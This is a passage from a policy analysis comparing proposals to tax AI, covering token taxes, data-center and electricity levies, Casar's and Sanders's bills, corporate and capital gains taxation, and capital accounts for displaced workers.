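| Tax at 30 cents per million tokens | $30 million | $30 million | $300 million |
| The same tax as a share of revenue | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Tax at 3% of revenue | $30 million | $3 million | $30 million |

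The fixed charge has become a 30% tax without any vote in Congress. To keep the tax at 3%, Congress would have to cut the charge to 3 cents, and cut it again the next time the price fell. A fixed charge would also push customers toward more expensive models, because 30 cents adds 3% to the price of a $10 model and 30% to the price of a $1 model.

A percentage avoids this, but it raises less money when prices fall. If the price of a token falls to a tenth and employers replace the same number of people with the same number of tokens, the tax raises a tenth as much. Amodei's "token tax" of 2025, at 3% of revenue, would have had this weakness. A government that wants to tax AI companies in line with what they earn should prefer the percentage. If it cares more about how much work AI is doing, the fixed charge tracks that somewhat better, although a better model may do more work with each token.

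Irwin and colleagues compare token taxes with taxes on calculations by imagining a developer that finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the calculations. A tax on calculations would then raise half as much, while a token tax would raise the same amount, so they consider tokens a steadier measure of the work AI replaces. But the token tax they recommend is a percentage of the customer's bill, so it would also raise less if the developer used its savings to cut the price. Their argument works for a fixed charge per token, or for a percentage if the price stays the same.

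### Which uses to tax, and at what stage

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood focus less on how to measure AI use than on who uses it and for what purpose. They divide the transition to very capable AI into two stages and recommend a different tax for each.

In the first stage, AI does more and more of the work but people still do nearly all of the consuming. Taxes on wages then stop being able to support a government, however high Congress sets them. Irwin and colleagues reproduce the formula for the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of GDP:

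maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is the labor share, and ε measures how much people cut back on taxable work when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the maximum revenue is 46% of GDP when the labor share is 60%. It falls to 18% when the labor share is 20%. That is roughly what the US federal government now collects from all its taxes, and raising that much would require a 91% tax on wages.

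Korinek and Lockwood would therefore shift the tax burden to consumption. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, because people pay the tax whether they spend wages or wealth. A 25% tax on purchases is equivalent to taking 20% of wages and 20% of existing wealth. A consumption tax would still collect money from owners of capital after wages have shrunk, and it doesn't discourage new investment.

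Korinek and Lockwood think a token tax makes sense at this stage only as a kind of sales tax. People who pay for a chatbot at home would pay it, but factories and research laboratories using the same model would be exempt, because taxing what businesses use in production would reduce output. For the same reason, they would mostly not tax computing power. Their shorter article for the Brookings Institution, *The future of tax policy* (2026), compares taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

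The second stage begins if AI systems themselves absorb a growing share of the economy's resources. An AI that ran a company might reinvest almost everything in data centers and power plants, paying little in wages and selling little that people consume. Taxes on wages and consumption would then raise little from it. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI's capital directly, including through compute taxes.

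They treat setting the rate as a harvesting problem. If the tax is too high, the AI's capital grows slowly and there is less to tax later, but if it is too low, people living now get little. In their simplest model, the best rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. A common value for β is 0.96, so the government would take about 4% of the AI's capital each year. The best rate in that model doesn't depend on how fast the AI's capital grows, but it does once they assume that people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later. With capital that can grow 20% a year before tax, the best rate is then about 11%.

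In the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood note, a few human owners could have the same effect as an AI with goals of its own if they already had all they wanted to consume and reinvested the rest. This seems the more likely route, given the personal fortunes in the trillions that Amodei imagines. The model assumes that the tax doesn't change how much the AI spends on its own purposes or where it operates, so the 4% is better read as an illustration than as a recommendation.

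The Brookings article discloses that Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and says that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations. The exemption for business use would spare AI companies tax on their sales to other companies, but Korinek and Lockwood take the argument for it from a standard result in tax theory that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971.

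The exemption for business users matters more than any other choice in the design, because an employer that replaces its clerks with AI would owe no token tax. A tax limited to final consumers can help to fund support for displaced workers, but it won't discourage employers from replacing them. Irwin and colleagues adopt the exemption too, even though they also want to remove the tax advantage of using a machine instead of hiring a person, which their tax could not do.

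The two stages also don't correspond to Anthropic's tiers, which depend mainly on unemployment and put token and compute levies in the same tier. Korinek and Lockwood would decide when to tax compute based on what the economy is using its resources for. They think the first stage may have already begun, and they would start modernizing consumption taxes now.

### Casar's token tax bill

Casar wants to tax businesses' use of AI and would not mind if the tax slowed that use. On 6 August 2026, he and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, the most detailed federal proposal for a tax on AI use. Ro Khanna of California joined as a sponsor two weeks later.

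The tax would apply to companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, sell access to them or modify them, with exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill-tracking service's summary, a company would calculate its tax in two ways and pay the larger amount:

- the token percentage (2% at first) × the fair market value of the tokens it processed;
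- the transaction percentage (3% at first) × (payments it received for AI services + certain dealings with related companies).

Casar explained why his plan uses two measures in a New York Times interview, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. He said AI companies now sell their product by the token and might game a tax on tokens by quickly changing what counts as one. His original plan, in May, guarded against this by measuring both tokens and the computing power used to train and run models. By August, the plan used revenue instead of computing power.

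His explanation doesn't quite match the token measure, which depends on the tokens' value, not their number. If a company made each token twice as long and charged twice as much for it, its tax would stay the same. Revenue would still be a useful backstop if companies stopped selling tokens and charged, for example, by the finished task.

The token calculation would rarely determine how much a company owes. When a company sells its tokens at market price, their value is about equal to its revenue, so 3% of revenue is more than 2% of token value. The token tax is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue. For example, a company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe $300 million under the revenue tax. If it also gave free users and its own engineers tokens worth $8 billion, the total token value would be $18 billion, and it would owe the token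 tax of $360 million instead.

The token measure is therefore mainly a way to tax AI that a company gives away, uses itself or sells very cheaply. Whether it would succeed depends on which tokens count. PRIA describes the base as tokens processed, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes it as the tokens companies sell, which would leave out free and internal use. The Treasury, working with the Departments of Commerce and Labor, would write the detailed rules, which would also have to cover cases where one company modifies another's model and resells it. Without a credit for tax already paid, the same use could be taxed twice.

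#### The link to unemployment

The 5% threshold above which both percentages rise is based on U-4, an unemployment rate that adds discouraged workers to the official count. Discouraged workers want a job and have looked for one in the past year, but have stopped because they believe there is none for them. U-4 is normally a few tenths of a point above the official rate, so the lowest percentages would apply today.

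This is a slightly better measure of damage from AI than the official rate that Anthropic uses. It would count some of the young graduates who have given up looking for work, though not those who have gone back to school. It still doesn't show why people are out of work, so an ordinary recession would raise the tax on AI companies just as mass automation would, although the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

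Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues in the press release from Casar's office that the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job loss prove wrong. She is only partly right. The rate would stay low, but the tax applies to AI sales, which could be very large even if AI mostly helped people do their jobs.

#### What the money would pay for

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. Casar modeled the agency on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. The agency would award competitive grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits rather than send money directly to displaced workers. Grant recipients would hire people in 17 fields, including child care, health, housing and infrastructure.

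The jobs would have to be full-time, which the bill defines as at least 30 hours a week, and pay at least the applicable minimum wage. They would come with health coverage comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. The main duties would have to be done by a person rather than a machine. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could go to existing federal training programs. The bill also authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study effects of AI such as lower pay and shorter hours.

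Casar prefers jobs to cash because he thinks people want to contribute, and he told the Times that he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic". Amodei, by contrast, is open to one.

The tax would take effect one year after the bill became law. The bill went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026) but has not come to a vote. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Casar would have to introduce it again.

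### Taxes on data centers

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax the data centers where AI runs. The main account of his tax is *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper by the committee's Democratic staff dated 6 August 2026. It describes an excise tax on the gross receipts of US data centers, meaning everything they take in before costs, at an unspecified "low single-digit rate". The company that operates a data center and can sell its services would owe the tax, even if another company owned the building. An AI company that rented all its computing power would not owe it.

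Wyden's staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies, and small in-house IT departments of businesses that don't sell AI or cloud services. They also want to reduce the tax on older facilities, since the building boom began in earnest at the end of 2023. If $1 million of a data center's $5 million of equipment dated from before 2024, the operator would pay 20% less. The largest companies would not get this reduction.

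Most of the design work went into preventing companies from avoiding the tax by eliminating their receipts. When Google or Microsoft runs its own AI in its own data center, for instance, no customer pays the data center. In such cases, the government would calculate a minimum taxable amount from the data center's costs. It would add part of the cost of buildings and equipment to annual expenses such as wages, rent and electricity, and then add a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on that amount or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

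To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a data center cost $6 billion, the formula counts a fifth of that each year, and annual expenses are $300 million. Those add up to $1.5 billion, and a 20% margin brings the minimum receipts to $1.8 billion. A 3% tax on that amount would be $54 million, even if the operator recorded no sales. If it sold $2.5 billion of computing to outsiders, it would owe $75 million instead.

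The staff suggest applying the minimum tax to any operator with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to any data center that provides more than half its services to a single customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. The second rule could easily cover a facility that works mainly for one big AI developer. Data centers in orbit would owe the tax on services to US customers, but the staff left open how to treat foreign data centers on the ground, which is a larger gap.

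A tax on receipts is owed even if the taxpayer makes no profit. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) applies a 3% rate to a model data center with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin. The new tax would be $6.6 million, a fifth of the center's $33 million profit. In Charlotte, North Carolina, total taxes would rise from 24% of profit to 44%. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes already take an estimated 80% of profit, the new tax would take the rest.

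Santa Clara has the heaviest taxes of the 12 places in the comparison, and Michel adds the new tax to the existing ones. Companies can normally deduct an excise tax from their taxable income, which would lower his figures somewhat. He also assumes that the operator couldn't raise its prices. But he is right that operators with thin margins would face the highest effective rates. If the same data center had a margin of 10%, the tax would take 30% of its profit.

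Wyden's staff asked for suggestions on how to spend the money and said his priority was direct help for people harmed by AI. On 23 October he announced further proposals. One would create the excise tax and exclude data centers from certain tax breaks, as Bramwell reports in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (2026). The Senate Finance Committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), presents the tax with measures to protect wages.

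#### Charging for electricity

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts would tax the energy that data centers use. Warren (2026) makes the proposal in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, an article published in Time two weeks before Anthropic's framework. She calls for a "reasonable excise tax" under which bigger data centers would pay more, but gives no rate. She would spend the revenue from this and other taxes on universal health care, free education and apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance.

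A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon offers an example of a possible rate. It would charge data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A 100-megawatt facility running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. The money could go to public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and hazardous waste cleanup, but not to displaced workers.

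Virginia's legislature adopted a tax of this type in the summer of 2026, an excise on the electricity that data centers use. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls it the first in the nation. Lawmakers kept the state's sales tax exemption for certain data center equipment, so Virginia still subsidizes the construction of data centers whose electricity use it now taxes.

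Electricity is the easiest of these bases to measure, because meters record it and nobody has to define a token or value free use. Operators that generate their own power would need separate meters. But electricity use is only loosely connected to jobs. A kilowatt-hour that runs an AI customer service agent would be taxed the same as one that streams a film, and the tax on each AI task would shrink as chips and models become more efficient. An energy tax is better suited to Salinas's aim of compensating communities for the burden of data centers than to supporting displaced workers.

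### Checking what companies report

Irwin and colleagues give the fullest account of how a government might enforce a token tax. Under their plan, a 10% tax on a $1 bill for tokens would send 10 cents to the government. The cloud company that runs the model would keep the records and report the total, which gives tax officials a source other than the AI company. Checks would go through up to three steps:

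1. The cloud company compares the AI company's reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use for that type of model. The idea comes from Norway's taxation of oil.
3. If there is still no reliable figure, the AI company has to show outside auditors how its model produced the tokens.

A company can cheat at the first step in several ways. A model can divide the same text into tokens in more than one valid way, so the company can bill the customer for the longer version and report the shorter one. It can also secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one it claims to be running. Reasoning tokens, the long working notes that many models write before they answer, are even harder to check because neither the customer nor the auditor sees them. A two-line reply may have taken anywhere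 from ten to ten thousand of these tokens.

Irwin and colleagues suggest research on three remedies. Auditors might learn to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. Developers could put a statistical watermark in a model's output to show which model wrote it, or run models in a sealed part of the chip that certifies the token count. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet made the first two remedies work reliably, so a government that introduced the tax today would have to rely on the third. AI companies would resist that remedy to protect their trade secrets. The paper's "high" score for how easily a government could audit a token tax therefore seems generous.

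Cloud companies also aren't always independent witnesses, because some of them develop AI themselves. Google, for example, runs Gemini in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a company that is both cloud provider and AI developer, but that company would then be checking its own tax return.

A percentage tax depends much less on counting tokens than a fixed charge per token does. If the tax is 10% of the bill, officials can compare the company's tax return with its invoices and its customers' payments, as they do for a sales tax. Hidden tokens matter little if the price already includes them. Token counts become essential when there is no separate bill for the AI, because it is free, bundled with something else or used inside the company that made it.

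#### Companies that run their own models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to tax. A company that runs one on its own servers buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax and no cloud company to keep records. A high token tax would encourage companies to do this. Irwin and colleagues propose an international registry of advanced chips, along with hardware that reports how its owner is using it. Both would take years to build and would involve governments in monitoring ordinary companies' computers.

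Under Casar's bill, a company that runs an open-weight model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This targets the right kind of use, but it would be hard to prove that a company had used the model that way. The case would be easy if a company dismissed 500 people and installed a model the next day, but a company that gradually hired fewer graduates could say it simply needed fewer, and the payroll data so far show reduced hiring, not dismissals.

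Taxes on data centers have an advantage here, because data centers are difficult to hide and use electricity whether or not anyone sells tokens. A large company running its own model would be subject to an energy tax like Salinas's once its data center passed one megawatt. Companies with smaller data centers would not owe that tax, and some of them would also avoid Wyden's because it exempts in-house IT departments.

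#### Collecting the tax where people use AI

A government also has to decide which sales it can tax. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens in the customer's country, wherever the model runs. If a customer in Argentina used an American model in a data center in Ireland, Argentina would collect the tax. An AI company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its servers to a low-tax country, and countries without AI companies would still get some revenue. The same rule would let the US tax a foreign company's sales to American users. A multinational customer might still try to buy tokens through an office in a country with no tax, so officials would need evidence of where its staff were using them.

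Many countries already collect value-added taxes on digital services, and Korinek and Lockwood would build a token tax into those taxes. The US has no federal value-added tax, so Congress would have to create a new excise tax or work through state sales taxes.

Anthropic would also face such taxes abroad. When European countries introduced digital services taxes, which fell mostly on American companies, the US threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against token taxes and suggest that groups of countries adopt them together. If Congress taxed tokens, the US would find it harder to object when other governments did the same.

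## Taxes on profits and investment gains, and public ownership

A tax on AI use applies to sales. Much of the wealth that Amodei expects would instead take the form of company profits and higher share prices, which the US already taxes. The government has so far collected little from those taxes on the leading AI developers and their owners, because the companies report losses and most owners haven't sold their shares. That is one reason some people want the government to take shares instead of cash.

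### Why the corporate income tax collects so little

The federal government takes 21% of a corporation's taxable profit. The candidates in Anthropic's framework do not include a higher corporate tax, though a higher rate would probably cost the company nothing at the moment. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made a net loss of $23.3 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. Companies usually can't deduct such charges from their taxable income, so the other $10 billion is a better, though still rough, guide to how far Anthropic is from owing tax.

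Anthropic may not be very far from a profit. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company "swung back" to an operating loss, which implies an operating profit shortly before. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) attributes the return to a loss to the cost of computing. That cost will keep rising, since Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within a year. OpenAI looks further from a profit. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss for the same quarter at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before, even though revenue had grown by about half.

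Losses also reduce tax in later years, because a company can carry them forward and deduct them from up to 80% of its profit each year. Suppose an AI company loses $10 billion a year for three years and then earns $20 billion a year. In the fourth year, it deducts $16 billion of old losses and pays $840 million in tax instead of $4.2 billion. In the fifth year, it deducts the remaining $14 billion and pays $1.26 billion. It doesn't pay the full amount until the sixth year, when the people its product displaced may have been out of work for a long time.

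Companies that own data centers also benefit from the 2025 tax law, which permanently lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. A cloud company that earns $10 billion before equipment costs and buys $8 billion of servers would owe about $1.8 billion for the first year if it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years. By deducting everything at once, it owes $420 million. The rule delays tax rather than canceling it, because the company has nothing left to deduct for those servers in later years. But a company can keep delaying tax as long as it buys more servers every year.

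Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, argue that the same rule favors machines over people. A business that buys a $500,000 machine, perhaps with a ten-year loan, deducts the full price in the first year, while a business that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years deducts the pay over those ten years. At a 5% interest rate, taking the deduction earlier is worth about $20,000. The example depends on the loan, because a business that pays cash for a machine deducts the cost when it pays, as it does with wages. Wamhoff and colleagues also want Congress to limit the deduction for interest, which would deal with the part of the advantage that comes from borrowing.

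Other suggestions include returning to the slower deductions of 2017, or matching deductions to the rate at which equipment wears out. Either change would bring in money sooner from profitable cloud companies, but not from a developer that rents its computing power and makes a loss, which is roughly Anthropic's position.

### How a gain can go untaxed

Amodei and Anthropic both suggest raising the capital gains tax as one option. This tax applies only when an owner sells, so the government doesn't count an increase in the value of shares as income until then, however large it is.

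Suppose an early investor puts $1 million into an AI company, and ten years later the shares are worth $100 million. The investor has paid no tax on the $99 million gain. How much the government collects depends on what the investor does with the shares. The table uses the top federal rate of 23.8% and leaves out state taxes and an exemption for some shares in small companies.

| What the investor does | Federal income tax on the gain |
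|---|---|
| Keeps the shares | None |
| Borrows $10 million against them | None |
| Sells a tenth of them for $10 million | $2.4 million |
| Sells them all | $23.6 million |
| Dies, and the heirs sell them all for $100 million | None |

The last row results from a rule that resets the purchase price to the market value on the date of death. The heirs count as having paid $100 million, so they have no gain to report. They may owe estate tax on a fortune of this size, but that is a separate tax that people can reduce or avoid with planning.

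If Congress raised the rate to 40%, the investor who sold everything would pay $39.6 million. The one who kept the shares would still pay nothing and would have a stronger reason not to sell. A higher rate is therefore a weak way to tax AI fortunes unless Congress also changes the rules on when a gain counts as income. Neither the framework nor Amodei's essay mentions those rules.

Anthropic's own stock market debut shows how small the taxable part of an offering can be. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Existing holders sold fewer than 24 million of the 980 million shares in the offering. The shares they sold were worth just under $2 billion, or about 0.13% of the company. The rest were new shares, and money that a company raises by selling its own shares isn't taxable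 income. More holders will presumably sell over time, since insiders usually have to wait some months after a debut.

Senator Wyden's bill, the Billionaires Income Tax Act, would tax the very wealthy each year on gains in shares with a market price, whether or not they sell. They could still wait to pay tax on hard-to-value assets until they sold them, but would then pay extra to cancel out the benefit of waiting. Anthropic's shares would have moved from the second group to the first when they started trading. Wamhoff and colleagues also describe milder proposals, such as taxing the gains of high-income households at the same rates as wages and limiting the exemption at death. They concede that reforms of this kind face technical and legal challenges, and they want a stronger corporate tax as a backup. The backup also matters because pension funds, university endowments and most foreign investors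 owe no US capital gains tax on their shares, whatever the rate.

### Value-added and windfall profits taxes

A value-added tax would reach AI wealth when someone spends it. Each business charges the tax on its sales and sends the government that amount minus the tax it paid its own suppliers. At a 10% rate, a law firm that buys $100 of AI pays $10 in tax, then deducts that $10 from the tax it collects from its clients, so the final buyer bears the tax. The government would collect money even if every AI developer made a loss. But a billionaire who reinvested nearly everything would pay very little, and the tax would also cover groceries unless Congress exempted them.

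A windfall profits tax, which the framework does not mention, is an extra tax on profits above some normal level. If a company had $100 billion invested and Congress set the normal return at 10%, a profit of $25 billion would include a windfall of $15 billion, and a 50% tax would take $7.5 billion. Today, Anthropic and OpenAI would pay nothing, and the tax would fall mainly on suppliers that already make large profits, such as chipmakers. A normal return would also be hard to define for a company that lost tens of billions of dollars before it earned a profit, because investors accepted those losses in the hope of an above-normal return.

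### The Sanders bill

A government that owned part of a company would not need to measure the company's profit or wait for its owners to sell. The economist Dean Baker has long argued that the corporate tax already resembles a partnership, because the government receives 21% of profits and shares in losses by letting companies deduct them. Baker proposes that companies give the government 21% of their shares instead of paying the tax, as the Michigan tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) recounts in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*.

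Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would take half. He released his bill on 18 June 2026, eight days after Anthropic published its framework, and based it on the work of two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. The text, Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would create a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a government owns. It would work as follows:

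1. A company qualifies if it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics.
2. If it has other businesses too, it must separate them from the AI business within 90 days.
3. The AI company issues new shares to the government until the government holds 50% of the total.
4. Whenever it issues more shares, including as pay for its staff, it issues an equal number to the government.
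5. A commission of seven people votes the government's shares and places directors on the company's board.
6. Each year Congress may spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care, education and housing.

The bill's findings name Anthropic as a supporter of an AI wealth fund, although Anthropic has only listed such funds as a possibility.

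#### Which companies, and how they would pay

The plan's text covers far more companies than early coverage suggested. Two weeks before its release, Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, described a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Axios (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, points out that the plan would give the government half of the AI business at companies from Amazon to Nvidia, and doubts that a large technology company can say where its AI business ends. There is no obvious line between the AI and non-AI parts of a search engine that writes its answers with a language model. The separated companies could not share directors, lend to each other or run joint ventures. Ninety days is very little time to separate them, given that AT&T had about two years for its breakup in the 1980s.

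Anthropic's share price and valuation imply that it has about 18 billion shares, so it would pay the tax by issuing another 18 billion to the government. If the whole company were still worth $1.5 trillion, each share would fall from $83 to $41.50 and the government's half would be worth $750 billion. Anthropic would pay no cash, and nobody would have to appraise the company, because the tax is set as a number of shares. A yearly tax on gains requires a valuation every time.

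The fourth step continues indefinitely, although Sanders describes the tax as "one-time". Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in its debut and raised $79 billion. If the bill had been in force, Anthropic would have had to give the government another 956 million shares for free. Investors would have known this and offered less for each share. In general, the government's holding would gain about 50 cents from every dollar a company raised this way, at the expense of the other owners. This part of the bill would be hardest on companies that are still losing money and need to sell shares to pay for computing power.

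#### Control of the companies

The president would appoint the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders submit, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. With half the votes, they could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, but they would need support from some private owners to pass one.

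The commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. In an article excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Peter Coy of the New York Times asks how the fund's managers should vote when the interests of investors and the public diverge. Under the bill, the fund's directors may pursue the five goals even against the company's financial interests, and nobody can sue them for it. But the fund's payouts depend on the value of the shares. If the commission made a company automate office work more slowly, that might protect some jobs but reduce the money available for people who had lost theirs.

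Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that a government with a stake in AI companies can't regulate them neutrally, since it also buys from, taxes and investigates them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Avi-Yonah, who is sympathetic to public stakes, worries that if AI caused serious harm, voters might blame the government, as part owner, for failing to prevent it. He would still give the government a "golden share", a special share that carries control over major decisions, which goes further than the limited governance rights in Bearer-Friend and Polcz's plan. The bill would give the government half of the votes, and with them much of that power.

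#### Where the yearly payment would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each person in the country. The estimate depends heavily on which companies count. *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, puts half the value of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion, and 5% of that would be about $370 a person. Under the bill, the Treasury would use market prices where they exist. For private companies such as OpenAI, it would use the latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and update the figure at least once a year.

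However, a fund that holds only shares doesn't automatically have cash to pay out. Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies don't typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares, which would shrink its stake. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake would fall to 30% after ten years. The text says only that no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. Axios reads this as a ban on selling, but it could also allow the commission to sell if it chooses.

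Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, reply that the fund's stake would be large enough for it to sell shares regularly without losing its influence. They add that the fund could collect dividends or the government could borrow against the shares. Selling would work for some years, and if the shares rose by more than 5% a year, the fund's dollar value would keep growing even as its percentage stake fell. Borrowing would provide cash sooner but would leave the government in debt if the shares collapsed.

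#### Whether it is a tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), published before the plan's text, argues that half of a company's stock is plainly property and that calling the seizure a tax doesn't exempt it from this rule. Otherwise, the post argues, the government could take over a house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. The post especially emphasizes control, which Sanders openly wants and which an ordinary tax doesn't transfer.

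Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells and use them to restore the state's oyster beds. The decision supports collecting a tax in something other than cash, but it is much weaker support for this bill, because Maryland took only a tenth of a by-product and gained no say in how anyone ran an oyster business. The bill describes its tax as an excise on AI activity, perhaps because the Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax on property among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. A court would probably look at what the tax does as well as what Congress calls it, so the bill seems to carry a serious legal risk.

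The moral dispute is about who owned the raw material. DeHaven argues that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that other people produced, mostly without paying them. The Volokh Conspiracy replies that almost everything builds on earlier knowledge, and that authors whose work was used illegally should sue for damages. If Sanders's argument rests on knowledge in general, it seems to justify a public claim on almost any product. It is stronger for specific works that companies used without permission, but then the money would belong to the authors, not to everyone equally.

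Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. OpenAI and President Trump have both said they like the idea of some public stake, but a voluntary one.

### Capital accounts

Anthropic's capital accounts would also give people a share in AI companies, but through an account that each person owns. For each child born from 2025 through 2028, the federal government already deposits $1,000 in an account that invests in US shares. Anthropic would make the program permanent and expand it, starting with young adults entering the workforce and people in the jobs most exposed to AI. Holders could withdraw money for retraining, moving or professional credentials.

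The accounts' weakness is that they take years to grow. If $1,000 earns 7% a year before inflation, it grows to $1,403 after five years, about a week's average pay, and to $3,870 after twenty. To give a displaced worker $20,000 in five years, the government would have to deposit about $14,300 now, and to give the same amount in twenty years it would still need to deposit about $5,200. Anthropic calls the accounts "slow-compounding" and says they can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon. It puts them in the first tier because they have to start before anyone needs them.

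AI shares could make the accounts grow faster. They could also partly protect account holders whose jobs are at risk, because if AI replaced a great deal of labor, AI companies might become very valuable just as those workers lost their wages. The protection is imperfect because the profits may go to other firms or to customers. Compared with Sanders's fund, the accounts would give people money they could count on without a yearly vote in Congress, but almost no say in what the companies do. If Congress forced companies to supply the shares, the accounts would raise the same constitutional question as the fund, on a smaller scale.

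### Timing, profit and falling share prices

| Instrument | When money arrives | Does it depend on profit? | Effect of a fall in AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | Once a company has a profit and has used up most of its old losses | Yes | Little, unless profits fall too |
| Capital gains tax | When owners sell | Only through the share price | Smaller gains, and losses that investors can deduct |
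| Value-added tax | With each purchase | No | Little, unless people spend less |
| Windfall profits tax | Once profits pass the normal level | Yes, and on a large one | Little, unless profits fall too |
| Tax on AI use | With each sale or return | No | Little, unless customers buy less AI |
| Sanders's fund | Shares within months, cash when companies pay dividends or the fund sells | Not at first, but dividends do | Smaller fund and smaller payments |
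| Capital accounts | After years of growth | Only through investment returns | Smaller balances |

The taxes on sales and consumption are best for displaced workers who need help within a year or two. Public ownership could provide more if AI companies later become extraordinarily profitable, but until then it exposes the public to changes in share prices.

Those prices can change a lot in a year. The PHLX semiconductor index fell by more than a third in 2022, and chipmakers are among the companies Sanders's bill would cover. If his $7 trillion fund lost a quarter of its value and didn't recover, the yearly payment would drop from about $1,030 a person to about $770. A short slump would affect the payment less, because the bill averages the fund's value at the end of each month. If the fund were down by a quarter for only the last two months of the year, the payment would fall by about 4%.

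Sanders's office says that if the shares lost value, the companies would bear the losses and not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but as the owner of half of each company it would bear half of any fall in value, and people who had come to rely on the payment would notice if it shrank. Alaska's dividend, which the bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

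With capital accounts, individuals would bear the loss, and some would be hurt more than others. If AI shares fell by a quarter, an account with half its money in them would lose an eighth of its value. A 25-year-old worker could wait for the shares to recover, but someone who lost a job in the same month might have to sell at the low price to pay for retraining.

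## Who would bear the tax, and whether it should slow automation

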